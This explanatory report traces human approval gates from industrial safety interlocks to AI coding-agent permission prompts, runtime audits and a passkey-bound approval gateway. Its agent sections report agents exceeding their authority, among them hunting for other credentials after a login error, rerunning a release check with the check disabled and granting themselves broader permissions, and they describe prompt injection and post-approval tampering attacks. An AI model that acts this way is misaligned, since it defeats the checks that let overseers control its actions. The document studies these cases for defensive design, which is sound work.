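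More recent US government advice is firmer. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with four other departments and agencies, recommends separating control systems from safety systems so that an intruder in one cannot compromise the other. It also recommends requiring a second proof of identity for changes to the logic of critical systems, and notes that existing plants commonly use physical access for this. A key switch can serve this purpose, but only if someone turns it back after each change.

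Basic security failures are still common. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that recent attacks affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been connected to the internet, or had default passwords or no passwords. A joint US advisory updated on 22 July 2026 tells owners of Rockwell Automation controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position, which is essentially the lesson of 2017.

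### How often workers defeat machine guards

Whoever left the key in program mode may have meant no harm. Two surveys by Germany's accident insurers give a better idea of how often ordinary employees disable a safeguard. The surveys covered the disabling of machine guards. A typical guard is a door with an interlock that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker who defeats the interlock can keep the machine running with the door open.

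For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected general estimates from about 1,000 workplace safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. Accounts differ on what the study's best-known figure, 37%, measures. According to the insurers' announcement, published by their umbrella organisation DGUV, people had tampered with at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applies the figure to protective devices instead. One machine can have several devices, so the two statements are not equivalent.

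The newer survey is DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people responded, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines: 17.2% temporarily, for a particular task, and 10% permanently. Permanent defeat is especially dangerous because it also endangers people who do not know about it.

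The surveys' estimates of 37% and 27% may not be directly comparable. The newer report describes the 2006 result as covering metalworking machines, and its own estimate for the wood and metal industries is 39.6%. If that is the right comparison, there has been no clear improvement, although 57.3% of the respondents believed that the practice had declined over the previous decade. Both surveys also rely largely on experts' estimates, and the newer one recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so its respondents may not be typical.

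The reasons are mostly practical. Respondents most often said that people defeat safeguards for fault-finding (63.3%), setting up and adjusting (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In all of these tasks, a worker may need to watch the machine move at close range, which is impossible if the machine stops whenever the guard opens. If the manufacturer has not provided a safe way to do this, the worker has to either defeat the guard or leave the work undone. A British study of computer-controlled machine tools, summarised in *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013), also identified poor machine design as an influence.

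How often people defeat a safeguard also depends on its type. In the German survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam and interfere less with normal work.

Managers often know. Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) reported a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard, and 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own staff do it during installation or servicing. Companies where managers tolerated the practice had worse results on every measure that DGUV compared:

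| | Managers tolerate it | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting a resulting accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

These are correlations, and tolerant companies may differ in other ways. For example, small firms were more likely both to tolerate the practice and to ignore it when buying machines. Still, tampering does serious harm. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from tampering with protective devices, some of them fatal.

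### Removing the incentive and controlling the exceptions

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, treats the temptation to defeat an interlock as a design problem. The designer identifies which tasks would be easier or faster without the guard, then changes the machine so that workers can do them with protection in place. One common solution is a set-up mode in which the machine moves slowly, and only while the worker holds down a control.

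If workers still have an incentive to bypass the interlock, the designer makes it harder to bypass. The standard's options include mounting the switch out of workers' easy reach, using coded parts that a simple substitute cannot imitate, fixing the parts permanently, and programming the control system to detect implausible signals. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* turns the first step into a checklist. Companies rate each incentive as slight or significant and deal first with the machines with the most incentives.

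If a plant fits a tougher switch before workers can set up the machine safely, the safeguard still conflicts with their work, and they will probably look for another way around it. Of the German respondents, 72.4% chose "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery or controls that detect tampering, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment from management.

A chemical plant cannot remove every reason for an override, because technicians have to test and repair sensors while the process is running. IEC 61511 therefore allows overrides under conditions. Take the technician who needs to test a temperature sensor:

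1. The plant must show that other measures will make up for the lost protection. For example, an operator could watch a second thermometer and be ready to stop the process by hand.
2. Somebody with the authority to do so must approve the override, and a key lock or password must protect the override switch.
3. The plant must set a maximum time for operating in this condition.
4. Operators must be able to see that the override is active, and the plant must record it in a log.

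The permit limits an override roughly as binding limits a payment approval, because it covers one shutdown function for a limited time. It is weaker in one respect, since a payment approval can expire automatically, whereas a time limit on paper works only if somebody restores the protection when the time is up. An alarm or an automatic timer can help, but an override that ends in the middle of a repair could trip the plant.

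CISA's 2026 guide takes a similar approach to computer access. It calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because a locked-out operator may be unable to prevent an accident, and suggests short-lived emergency accounts with strict auditing. Without an official exception for emergencies, people are more likely to create an unofficial one. For planned changes, the guide describes a formal process in which engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff each review the proposal before a manager authorises it, with a full backup before and after the change.

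### The Therac-25

A software bug can disable a safeguard without anyone intending it. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

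The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger electron beam, with a metal target between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received an enormous dose.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against a dangerous set-up. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The manufacturer's safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them.

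In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The screen showed the correction, but the software had not applied it to all of the equipment, and the patient received an overdose. The machine then paused with a cryptic error number and indicated that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. The operator, who was used to frequent minor faults, pressed the key to proceed and delivered a second overdose. This was spoofing by a bug, because the operator approved the treatment on the basis of a false display.

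In the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, a software error removed a safety check. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and zero meant that no check was necessary. The counter could not count past 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th step. If the operator started the treatment at that moment, the program skipped the check.

The older Therac-20 turned out to have the same editing fault as the machine in Tyler. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses on one Therac-20 kept blowing when new students used it, and later traced this to the way they edited the settings. Hardware interlocks had stopped the beam each time, so the fault blew fuses but harmed nobody. The Therac-20's good record was therefore poor evidence that its software was safe.

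The manufacturer's eventual repairs restored independent protection, including a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse. After a dose-related fault, operators could no longer continue by pressing one key and had to re-enter all the settings. A designer who wants to replace an interlock with software can learn from this by first recording each time the interlock acts and finding out why, because an interlock that seems unnecessary may be stopping errors that nobody has counted.

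### AI in operational technology

Plant owners are now considering AI for some of this work. In December 2025, nine agencies, including CISA, from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guide says that people remain responsible for safety, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can produce plausible but false information.

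The guide advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. For AI systems that change control logic, it recommends triggers that bring in a person, such as a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. It also favors designs that send plant data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the plant's network. An AI that only receives data can recommend a repair or a new setting, but an engineer has to put the change through the plant's usual review, so approval does not depend on the AI obeying an instruction to ask first.

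The guide describes some limits of human approval. Problems with an AI that directly controls equipment can escalate before operators notice. False alarms can distract operators, and staff who rely on the AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The guide therefore calls for a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and for training operators to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

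The safety instrumented system still has to act when an operator is too late, but the 2025 guide does not explicitly require owners to keep it independent of the AI. The 2026 zero-trust guide partly fills this gap because it recommends separating safety systems from control systems, although it was written mainly with human intruders in mind. Both guides are voluntary. Together, they support a design in which the safety controller's key stays in the run position and the AI can neither reprogram the controller nor reach its network.

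The speed of AI-driven attacks strengthens the case for physical barriers. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) describes tests at an isolated laboratory in which AI models got from a breach at the network's edge to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and allied agencies published guidance on AI agents that deals mainly with office systems and refers plant owners to the 2025 document. It also requires the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval, a rule that applies equally well to a control room.

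## Permission prompts in AI agents and who can turn them off

In a coding agent, the approval gate is software, and its settings are usually stored in text files on the computer where the agent works. Editing text files is a large part of the agent's work. Removing the gate can therefore be much easier than turning a key at a cabinet, since a person, a faulty program or the agent itself may only need to change one line in the right file.

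### The path of a tool call

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a program that fails its tests, and the model decides to run the tests first. The model sends the agent runtime a request that names a tool, here the command line, and the command to run. According to Anthropic's documentation, the runtime checks the request against the user's deny rules first, then the "ask" rules, which force a prompt, and then the allow rules. The first matching rule applies, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

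If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. In Manual mode, the runtime asks the programmer before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second AI model reviews the action instead. In bypass mode, the runtime skips the prompt. If the command goes ahead, the runtime passes the command's output back to the agent's model, which proposes the next step.

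If the programmer chooses "yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, the runtime saves an allow rule in the project's settings, and the rule applies to every later session in that project. The runtime offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

Permission rules for shell commands compare text, and an agent can often start the same program with a differently written command. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the operating system's sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent writes the command.

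### Three places for the check

The simplest place for the check is inside the agent's own process, where the runtime applies the rules just described, but this makes the check part of the program it is supposed to control. The user can change the settings, and so can any program running under the user's account, including commands the agent runs, unless something else prevents it. Developers who build their own agents often add a function that the runtime calls when an action needs approval. Kodathala and colleagues count such a function as within the agent's reach by construction, because whoever compromises the agent's process also controls the function.

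The order of permission checks can remove the human approval step even without an attacker. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, a tool call that a rule or mode approves at an earlier step never reaches the developer's own approval function. Anthropic warns that permission checks in that function are "silently bypassed" for that tool. A developer could test the function, find that it works, and later disable it for some actions by adding a convenient allow rule elsewhere.

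The second place is the operating system's sandbox, which limits the files a command can change and the network addresses it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands in Codex, the company's coding agent, can by default write only to the current workspace and cannot use the network. Codex prompts the user for approval when a command needs more access. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and any program it starts, so they do not depend on how the model words its request. The user still controls the settings and can start Codex with neither a sandbox nor approvals. But a command inside the sandbox cannot change the limits, and Codex keeps its settings folder in the workspace read-only.

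A sandbox has no check on what an action means, so one that allows connections to a bank allows a payment of 2,000 dollars as well as one of 200. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while the permission rules cover every tool. Turning the sandbox on can reduce human approval, because Claude Code then runs sandboxed shell commands without asking by default, unless an ask rule requires a prompt for that kind of command. This default suits running tests, but it is a poor choice when a command could do harm inside the sandbox, such as deleting the only copy of a file in the workspace.

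The third place is a gateway on another machine. It holds the credentials for the bank or mail server, and the agent can only send it requests. In ASU, a gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the agent holds only a session token. The gateway's administrator controls both the settings and the check, and neither the agent nor software on the programmer's computer can change either.

The gateway protects only the actions that have to go through it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the model choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. If the runtime still has its own copy of a credential, the agent can reach the service without going through the gateway. A gateway also needs somebody to run it and a precise description of every tool, so it is awkward for controlling thousands of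 small edits to local files. A sensible division for a coding agent is a sandbox for work on the machine and a gateway for actions that affect anything outside it.

### Users who turn the prompts off

Programmers remove many of the prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

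Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because the agent can write the program itself. It is not clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had in effect exempted the whole command line from approval. Otherwise, about half had.

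The 62% combines very different choices. A permanent approval for one project's test command is narrow and often reasonable, whereas bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts. The 25% figure does not show how many of the sessions ran in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines, the only places Anthropic tells people to use bypass mode. Anthropic published these numbers in an announcement that argued for replacing prompts with automated review, so it had a reason to show that people were avoiding the prompts. Still, the numbers record what users actually did, unlike the German estimates for machine guards.

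Permission prompts interrupt work, so people look for ways around them, much as they do with safeguards in factories. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, fatigue with the prompts was pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. A sandbox, like a slow set-up mode on a factory machine, can help by allowing routine work without an exemption that also covers dangerous actions.

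Claude Code limits some of the damage that can result from turning off permission prompts. Deny rules still apply in bypass mode, so a tool the user has forbidden outright stays blocked. A project's own settings files cannot start a session in bypass mode, which matters because programmers often download projects written by strangers. In an interactive session, a project's allow rules take effect only after the user has seen them and agreed to trust the folder. The project's deny and ask rules apply without this step because they can only restrict the agent.

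Add-ons are a less obvious way to remove the approval step. On a personal set-up, a type of Claude Code add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block. If the machine has settings from an administrator, or the user is signed in to a Team or Enterprise account, the deny rule takes precedence by default. Anyone who installs a mod on a personal set-up is therefore trusting its author not to bypass the approval step.

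### Bugs and weak defaults

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, most of them toolkits for building agents. The researchers wrote a test program for each runtime and ran nine of them in isolated environments. A script replaced the AI model, so the results did not depend on a real model's behavior. They examined the tenth runtime, OpenClaw, only by reading its released code. They did not test the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

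In many of these runtimes, an agent that needs approval pauses, and the runtime stores the pending request until someone answers. A binding failure can occur if somebody can change the stored request between the answer and the execution. The audit also tested whether one approval could lead to two executions, and whether anything limited how many requests an agent could send a person. One of the ten runtimes had no approval mechanism, and not every test applied to the others.

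| Property | Runtimes measured | Held | Held in part | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved action could not change before it ran | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| One approval allowed only one execution | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The runtime limited floods of requests | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The runtimes that kept the action fixed show that ordinary technology is enough. The OpenAI Agents SDK ties each request's identifier to one exact set of arguments and stops if they differ. The toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, keeps the arguments on the server. The runtime that only partly succeeded protected the stored request from anyone using the normal interface, but not from someone who could write to the session database.

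The five runtimes with partial results on single use all recorded a used approval only in the run's saved state, so restoring an older state made the approval usable again. The unique number and expiry time suggested for the bookkeeper's approval would prevent this. The results on floods of requests were uniformly bad. In five runtimes, one turn by the model could send the approver 20 requests.

None of the runtimes produced an approval record that an outsider could verify, according to the researchers' reading of the code and documentation. The runtimes stored an approval as an unsigned mark in the run's data. If a payment were disputed, a company could show that its database contained a "yes", but not that its bookkeeper had given it.

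These findings apply to the approval step a developer gets by default. A careful team can close several of the gaps, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. It should also test its own installation after each update, because the researchers found a published weakness in versions of one toolkit newer than those the original warning listed as affected.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), the developer of a desktop agent runtime called Crewroom turned 30 common design decisions into a checklist and applied it to that product. The results were similarly mixed, with 11 items holding, 14 failing and 5 untested. Of the nine items on permissions, three held, including the rule that standing approvals must be out of the model's reach. Four failed, including the rule that the runtime must decide refusals before anything else. Joshi assessed only one product and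 had no second assessor, so the results are weak evidence about other runtimes. Still, a developer who had thought hard enough about the approval step to write down its requirements had shipped a product that missed many of them.

Some defaults depend on information from outside the agent. Codex always asks for approval when an outside tool's description labels an action as destructive. This protects the user if the tool's author labelled the action correctly, but if the author forgot the label, Codex may not ask.

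### Agents that exceed their authority

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the task and tries to complete it, but goes further than the user would have approved.
- **Honest error.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it treats a shared resource as a test copy.
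- **Prompt injection.** Text in a file, web page or tool result redirects the agent to somebody else's task.
- **Misaligned aims.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic attributes several incidents in its internal log to overeager agents. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. The company also describes cases, adapted from the log, in which agents tried to get around obstacles. After a login error, one agent began searching for other credentials instead of asking. Another agent failed a check before a software release and tried again with the check turned off.

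Neither of those two agents needed a hostile motive. An agent trying to finish a task may treat a failed safety check like any other error, as something to get past. It may treat a refusal at the approval gate the same way, because the refusal also keeps it from finishing the task.

An honest error can look the same from outside. When a user wrote "cancel my job", an agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to a colleague. In a later incident, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. An automated reviewer stopped it before the commands ran. Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when fixing the problem, because a clearer request may restrain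 an overeager agent but will do little against a stranger's instructions in a web page.

Anthropic wrote that it evaluates every model it releases for misaligned aims but did not "currently see this in practice". The statement dates from the period of Claude Opus 4.6 and covers only its own models. If that changed, an approval gate that works only when the agent has no aims of its own would have to be replaced.

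The incident log gives examples of the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. Anthropic gives a rate for sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded these sessions and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate in ordinary sessions is presumably much lower. In the sessions with harmful actions, the human approval step was in use but did not prevent the harm.

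#### An experiment on self-granted permissions

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) measures how often agents weaken their own restrictions. The work began with an incident in Dispach, a runtime that gives each agent a tool for changing its own configuration. A user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write. The agent added the folder to its list of permitted locations and then created the file.

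The experiment used 12 requests that could lead an agent to change one of six protected settings, such as who may send it messages or which commands it must refuse. Half of the requests named the change. The others described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wireless network. With no protection, a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 trials. These were 17 of the 36 trials that named the change and 8 of the 36 that described only a goal. The original incident did not recur in 24 attempts.

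Every request gave the model general permission to change its settings, and Hossain and Mahmud describe the results as compliance rather than initiative. But a person who wants to connect one laptop has not necessarily agreed to open the agent to the whole local network. The tool also cannot distinguish the owner's requests from those of a stranger whose message reached the agent, so an agent that complies can give a stranger more access.

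Telling the model not to make the changes worked only partly. A prohibition that listed the settings by name stopped every request that used those names, but the model still made 10 forbidden changes in 36 trials where the request described a goal instead. A prohibition that described the forbidden effects showed the opposite pattern. With both prohibitions, the model made 4 forbidden changes in 36 trials, compared with 12 in the same run without any protection.

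The researchers then added a check to the configuration tool itself, so that the tool refused to save changes to the protected settings. Agents running on the frontier model and a small one attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 trials, and the tool saved none. This result is informative because the agents did attempt forbidden changes. In an earlier test of Dispach's defences against prompt injection, no harmful action succeeded in six cases, but the model attempted none, so the test never reached the gate.

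### Protecting the settings

The check in Dispach has a large gap, which its designers acknowledge. It covers only one tool, so an agent with command-line access can change the configuration file another way. A rule about settings has to cover every way the agent can write to them. The Codex sandbox comes closer, because it makes the settings folder read-only for any command run inside the sandbox. Claude Code treats its settings folder as a protected path. According to Anthropic, the runtime never automatically approves a write to such a path, except in bypass mode and in planning sessions where bypass mode is available. A user who starts in bypass mode therefore gives up the prompt that guards the permission settings.

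The Dispach check also blocks the owner from widening the agent's limits through conversation. The owner has to edit the file directly. This is inconvenient, but it keeps the limits from being changed by a chat request that may not have come from the owner.

#### Policies that users cannot override

In a company, an administrator can take some of these choices away from individual programmers. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a policy that overrides nearly all of a user's own settings. The policy can turn off bypass mode and make Claude Code ignore every permission rule except the administrator's. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates "requirements", which users cannot override, from "managed defaults", which they can change during a session. An administrator who wants to keep the approval step in place therefore needs to make it a requirement. OpenAI's own set-up, described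 in *Running Codex safely*, requires the sandbox and asks for approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar internet domain.

The strength of such a policy depends on where the company stores it. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* uses a common solution, a system folder that only an administrator can write to. For companies that manage their employees' machines, Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* recommends storing the policy on the device rather than delivering it from Anthropic's servers, because the operating system can then protect the file from the user. Users can edit one of the two Windows registry locations for a Claude Code policy, so Claude Code gives that location the lowest priority. Programmers with administrator rights on their own laptops can presumably edit the protected file as well.

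A policy can also miss some of the sessions it should cover. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines do not read a policy file on the programmer's laptop, so a company that runs sessions in both places also needs a server policy. But by default, Claude Code takes most settings only from the highest-ranking policy it finds and ignores the rest without warning. If somebody adds a short server policy, which outranks the laptop file, a strict laptop file can lose most of its effect. The program's status command shows which policy is active.

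#### Credentials within the agent's reach

The agent that searched for other credentials after a login error could have used only those it could access. In the cloud version of Codex, passwords and keys are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. The agent can then use the installed software but cannot get the keys used to download it.

A credential can also give far more power than the task requires. At Anthropic, when someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer detected the mismatch, but that check would have been unnecessary if an administrator had blocked the agent from assigning that role. Limiting credentials protects against all four causes of overstepping, and it still works after a user turns off the prompts.

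#### What happens when a check breaks

A gate should fail closed, meaning the action does not run if the check cannot reach a decision. In their automated reviews, Codex blocks an action if the reviewer fails or runs out of time, and Claude Code denies an action if its server returns no verdict. When a script starts Claude Code without a user present, recent versions also refuse by default any action that needs human approval, unless the developer has arranged approval in another way.

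Claude Code is less consistent when it cannot load a policy file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a managed policy file with broken syntax stopped every session on the machine. If the file was intact but the programmer's account had no permission to read it, sessions started without the policy, and only a line in the status report showed this. An administrator who made the file's permissions too strict could therefore remove the policy while trying to protect it. The handbook describes the program as of August 2026, and Anthropic may have changed this since.

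When every entry in certain policy lists of forbidden items was invalid, the program blocked nothing, whereas a faulty list of permitted items generally blocked too much. The handbook therefore advises administrators to use a list of permitted items for any control that must still work after a typing error. Mistakes in such a list are also likely to be found sooner, because programmers will quickly complain if they cannot reach a permitted service but are unlikely to report that a forbidden one still works.

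## Tying a person's signature to one action

Protected settings and a gate that fails closed ensure that the system asks a person before it acts, but not that it then carries out the action the person approved. Several of the agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited lack this second guarantee. Banks faced the same problem in online payments, and a European regulation from 2018 requires them to solve it.

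### Dynamic linking in payments

If a one-time code shows only that the customer is present, it works for any payment. A fraudster who changes the account number while the customer is typing the code gets a valid approval for the wrong transfer. The European remedy is dynamic linking, which makes the code valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

Article 5 of the regulation also requires the payment provider to protect the information shown to the payer throughout the approval, so the rule covers the display as well as the code. The European Banking Authority explains that dynamic linking applies to remote electronic payments.

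The regulation does not prescribe a technology. Its preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible ways to produce the code. For example, a bank could compute the code from a secret key, the amount and the payee. When the payment order arrives, the bank recomputes the code using the amount and payee in the order. If either has changed, the code will be different.

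The rule is looser when a customer approves several payments at once. The code must then be specific to the total and the payees, but the article has no explicit requirement for the individual amounts. Read literally, it would let the split between the payees change after approval. Many agent actions have more important details than a payment. An email has recipients, copied recipients, text and attachments, and a change to any of them can do harm. An approval for an agent's action must therefore cover every argument of the request.

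### How a passkey signs

Most people who use passkeys use them to log in to websites. When someone sets one up, the device creates a pair of keys for that one service, keeps the private key and gives the service the public key. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, and Kodathala and colleagues describe what happens at each later use:

1. The service sends a challenge, a value it has not used before.
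2. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to. The user does not supply this address, so a look-alike site cannot obtain a signature that works on the real one.
3. The device checks the person by fingerprint, face or PIN, and records that it did so.
4. The device signs this record together with a digest of the challenge and the address.
5. The service verifies the signature with the public key, and confirms that the challenge, the address and the record of the check are what it expected.

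During a login, the device signs a random challenge, so the signature shows only that somebody who can unlock the device is logging in now. For an approval, the service can instead compute the challenge from the action, so that the signature also commits the signer to that action. Ordinary phones can produce this signature without modification.

### The ASU gateway

Kodathala and colleagues built ASU, a gateway that applies this method to any tool an agent can call. In the bookkeeper's case, the agent has no bank credentials and sends the gateway a request to pay 200 dollars to account A.

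The gateway first rewrites the request in a standard form. Two programs can describe the same payment differently, for example by listing the fields in another order, and the digests would then differ. ASU therefore fixes the order of the fields and the format of each value. The resulting record includes the tool, every argument with its type, all recipients, the user, the session and an expiry time, but not the agent's explanation. A payment tool accepts only a fixed list of arguments, with at most one amount and one currency, and the gateway refuses a request that contains anything else.

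The gateway then computes the digest of this record, *h*, with SHA-256, one of the methods in NIST's standard:

> *h* = SHA-256(the request in standard form)

If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the request and gives the agent only an approval number. It computes the challenge for the bookkeeper's passkey from five items:

> challenge = SHA-256(label, *h*, approval number, nonce, grant digest)

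The label marks the signature as an ASU approval. The nonce is a random value that the gateway uses only once. The grant digest stays empty unless the bookkeeper also agrees to similar future payments. ASU puts the five items into named fields before computing the digest, because joining them directly could be ambiguous. For example, approval number 1 followed by the value 23 would give the same text, 123, as approval number 12 followed by the value 3, so one signature would be valid for both.

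The bookkeeper opens a page that the gateway sends directly to the phone, reads the payment and unlocks the passkey. The gateway verifies the signature and marks the request as approved. When the agent returns with the approval number, the gateway marks the approval as used and then makes the stored payment. It marks the approval in a single step, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed. The gateway's own work takes a few milliseconds, so leaving out the binding would save almost no time.

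#### The invoice with one detail changed

Suppose the bookkeeper has approved 200 dollars to account A. The table shows what the gateway does next in five cases.

| What happens after the approval | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent returns with the approval number | A stored request with an unused approval | 200 dollars go to account A |
| The agent returns with an amount of 2,000 dollars | The new digest differs from *h* | No payment |
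| The agent returns with account B | The new digest differs from *h* | No payment |
| The agent uses the approval number again | The approval is already used | No payment |
| Somebody attaches the old signature to a new request | The new request has a different challenge | No payment |

A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long. If digests behave like random numbers, an altered payment has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷, of having the same digest as the original. The same check therefore rejects both a one-cent correction and a theft, with no need to determine whether the change is suspicious.

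Binding does not help if the agent asks for 2,000 dollars in the first place. The gateway then computes the digest of a 2,000-dollar payment, the phone shows 2,000 dollars, and the bookkeeper has to notice that the amount is wrong.

A firm that pays the same supplier every week may not want to approve each payment separately. ASU lets the approver tick "allow similar", which creates a grant that permits later requests. The gateway writes the grant's terms and includes the grant's digest in the challenge, so the passkey signs those terms too. The amount may vary up to a limit, and some free text may also vary, but recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses must stay the same. A grant covers one tool in one session and has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. It is still a weaker check than a separate approval for each payment, because the approver is deciding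 on payments that nobody has requested yet.

### What the proof establishes

Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that can prove that a protocol has a property or find an attack that breaks it. Their model assumes a fully hostile agent that chooses every request, sees every signature and every reply from the gateway, and can send the gateway any message in any number of sessions.

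The researchers stated 53 lemmas, and Tamarin returned the verdict they expected for each one. This does not mean that ASU has 53 proven guarantees. Some of the lemmas concern weaker designs, or ASU with an assumption taken away, and there the expected verdict was that an attack exists. For ASU itself, the main results are these:

- **Binding.** If an action runs under an approval number, the person's passkey signed the digest of that action for that number.
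- **Single use.** Each approval number leads to at most one execution.
- **Evidence.** An outsider who has only the public key will accept a record of an approval only if the passkey signed exactly that record.
- **Limits on grants.** An action under a grant has the tool and recipient that the person approved, and its amount is no higher than the approved one.
- **Human approval.** If an action runs, the person approved that action beforehand.

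The last result matters most to users, and it depends on three assumptions. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions from the model, Tamarin found an attack.

The approval step assumes that the person decides from the trusted fields of the card, not from the agent's explanation. The agent can write that it is sending $5 to Alice while the request sends $500 to somebody else. If the person relies on the explanation and approves, the passkey correctly signs the digest of the $500 payment.

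Enrolment must be closed, meaning that only the person who holds the device can register the first passkey for an account. Otherwise the agent could register its own key for a user who has none and approve its own requests. ASU prevents this by requiring a one-time enrolment token, which the user receives outside the agent's channels. Binding and evidence also depend on this assumption, because a signature from the agent's own key is worth little. Single use does not depend on any of the three assumptions.

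The page on the phone must show the card that belongs to the challenge it passes to the passkey. The passkey cannot check this, because it never displays the challenge. If the page shows the wrong card, the record still proves which digest the key signed, but the person may have been looking at another payment.

When the researchers removed the step in ASU that marks an approval as used, only the single-use property failed. When they instead replaced the passkey with a code computed from a key shared by both sides, only the ability to prove an approval to outsiders failed, because either side could have produced the code. An organisation that never needs such proof could therefore use a shared key and keep the other properties.

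Besides the three assumptions, the proof takes for granted that two different requests never have the same digest. It does not cover the free text that a grant leaves open. It also applies only to a model of the gateway. The researchers rely on tests to check the gateway itself, which is about 5,600 lines of Python.

### Changes after approval in scripted trials

The researchers also tested ASU against a scripted hostile agent and compared it with other designs. In one of these, "unbound" approval, the person uses a passkey on a phone to approve a run or a session rather than a specific request. The phone, fingerprint check and signature are the same as in ASU, so the comparison isolates the effect of binding the approval to a specific request.

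Four of the scripts attacked after the person had approved an action. One replaced the action's arguments, one used the approval twice, one extended a permission to a new recipient, and one redirected a file link so that the approved path led elsewhere. All four succeeded in every trial against the unbound design and in none against ASU. One-time codes did not stop the replaced arguments or the redirected link in any trial, because a code contains no information about the action it unlocks.

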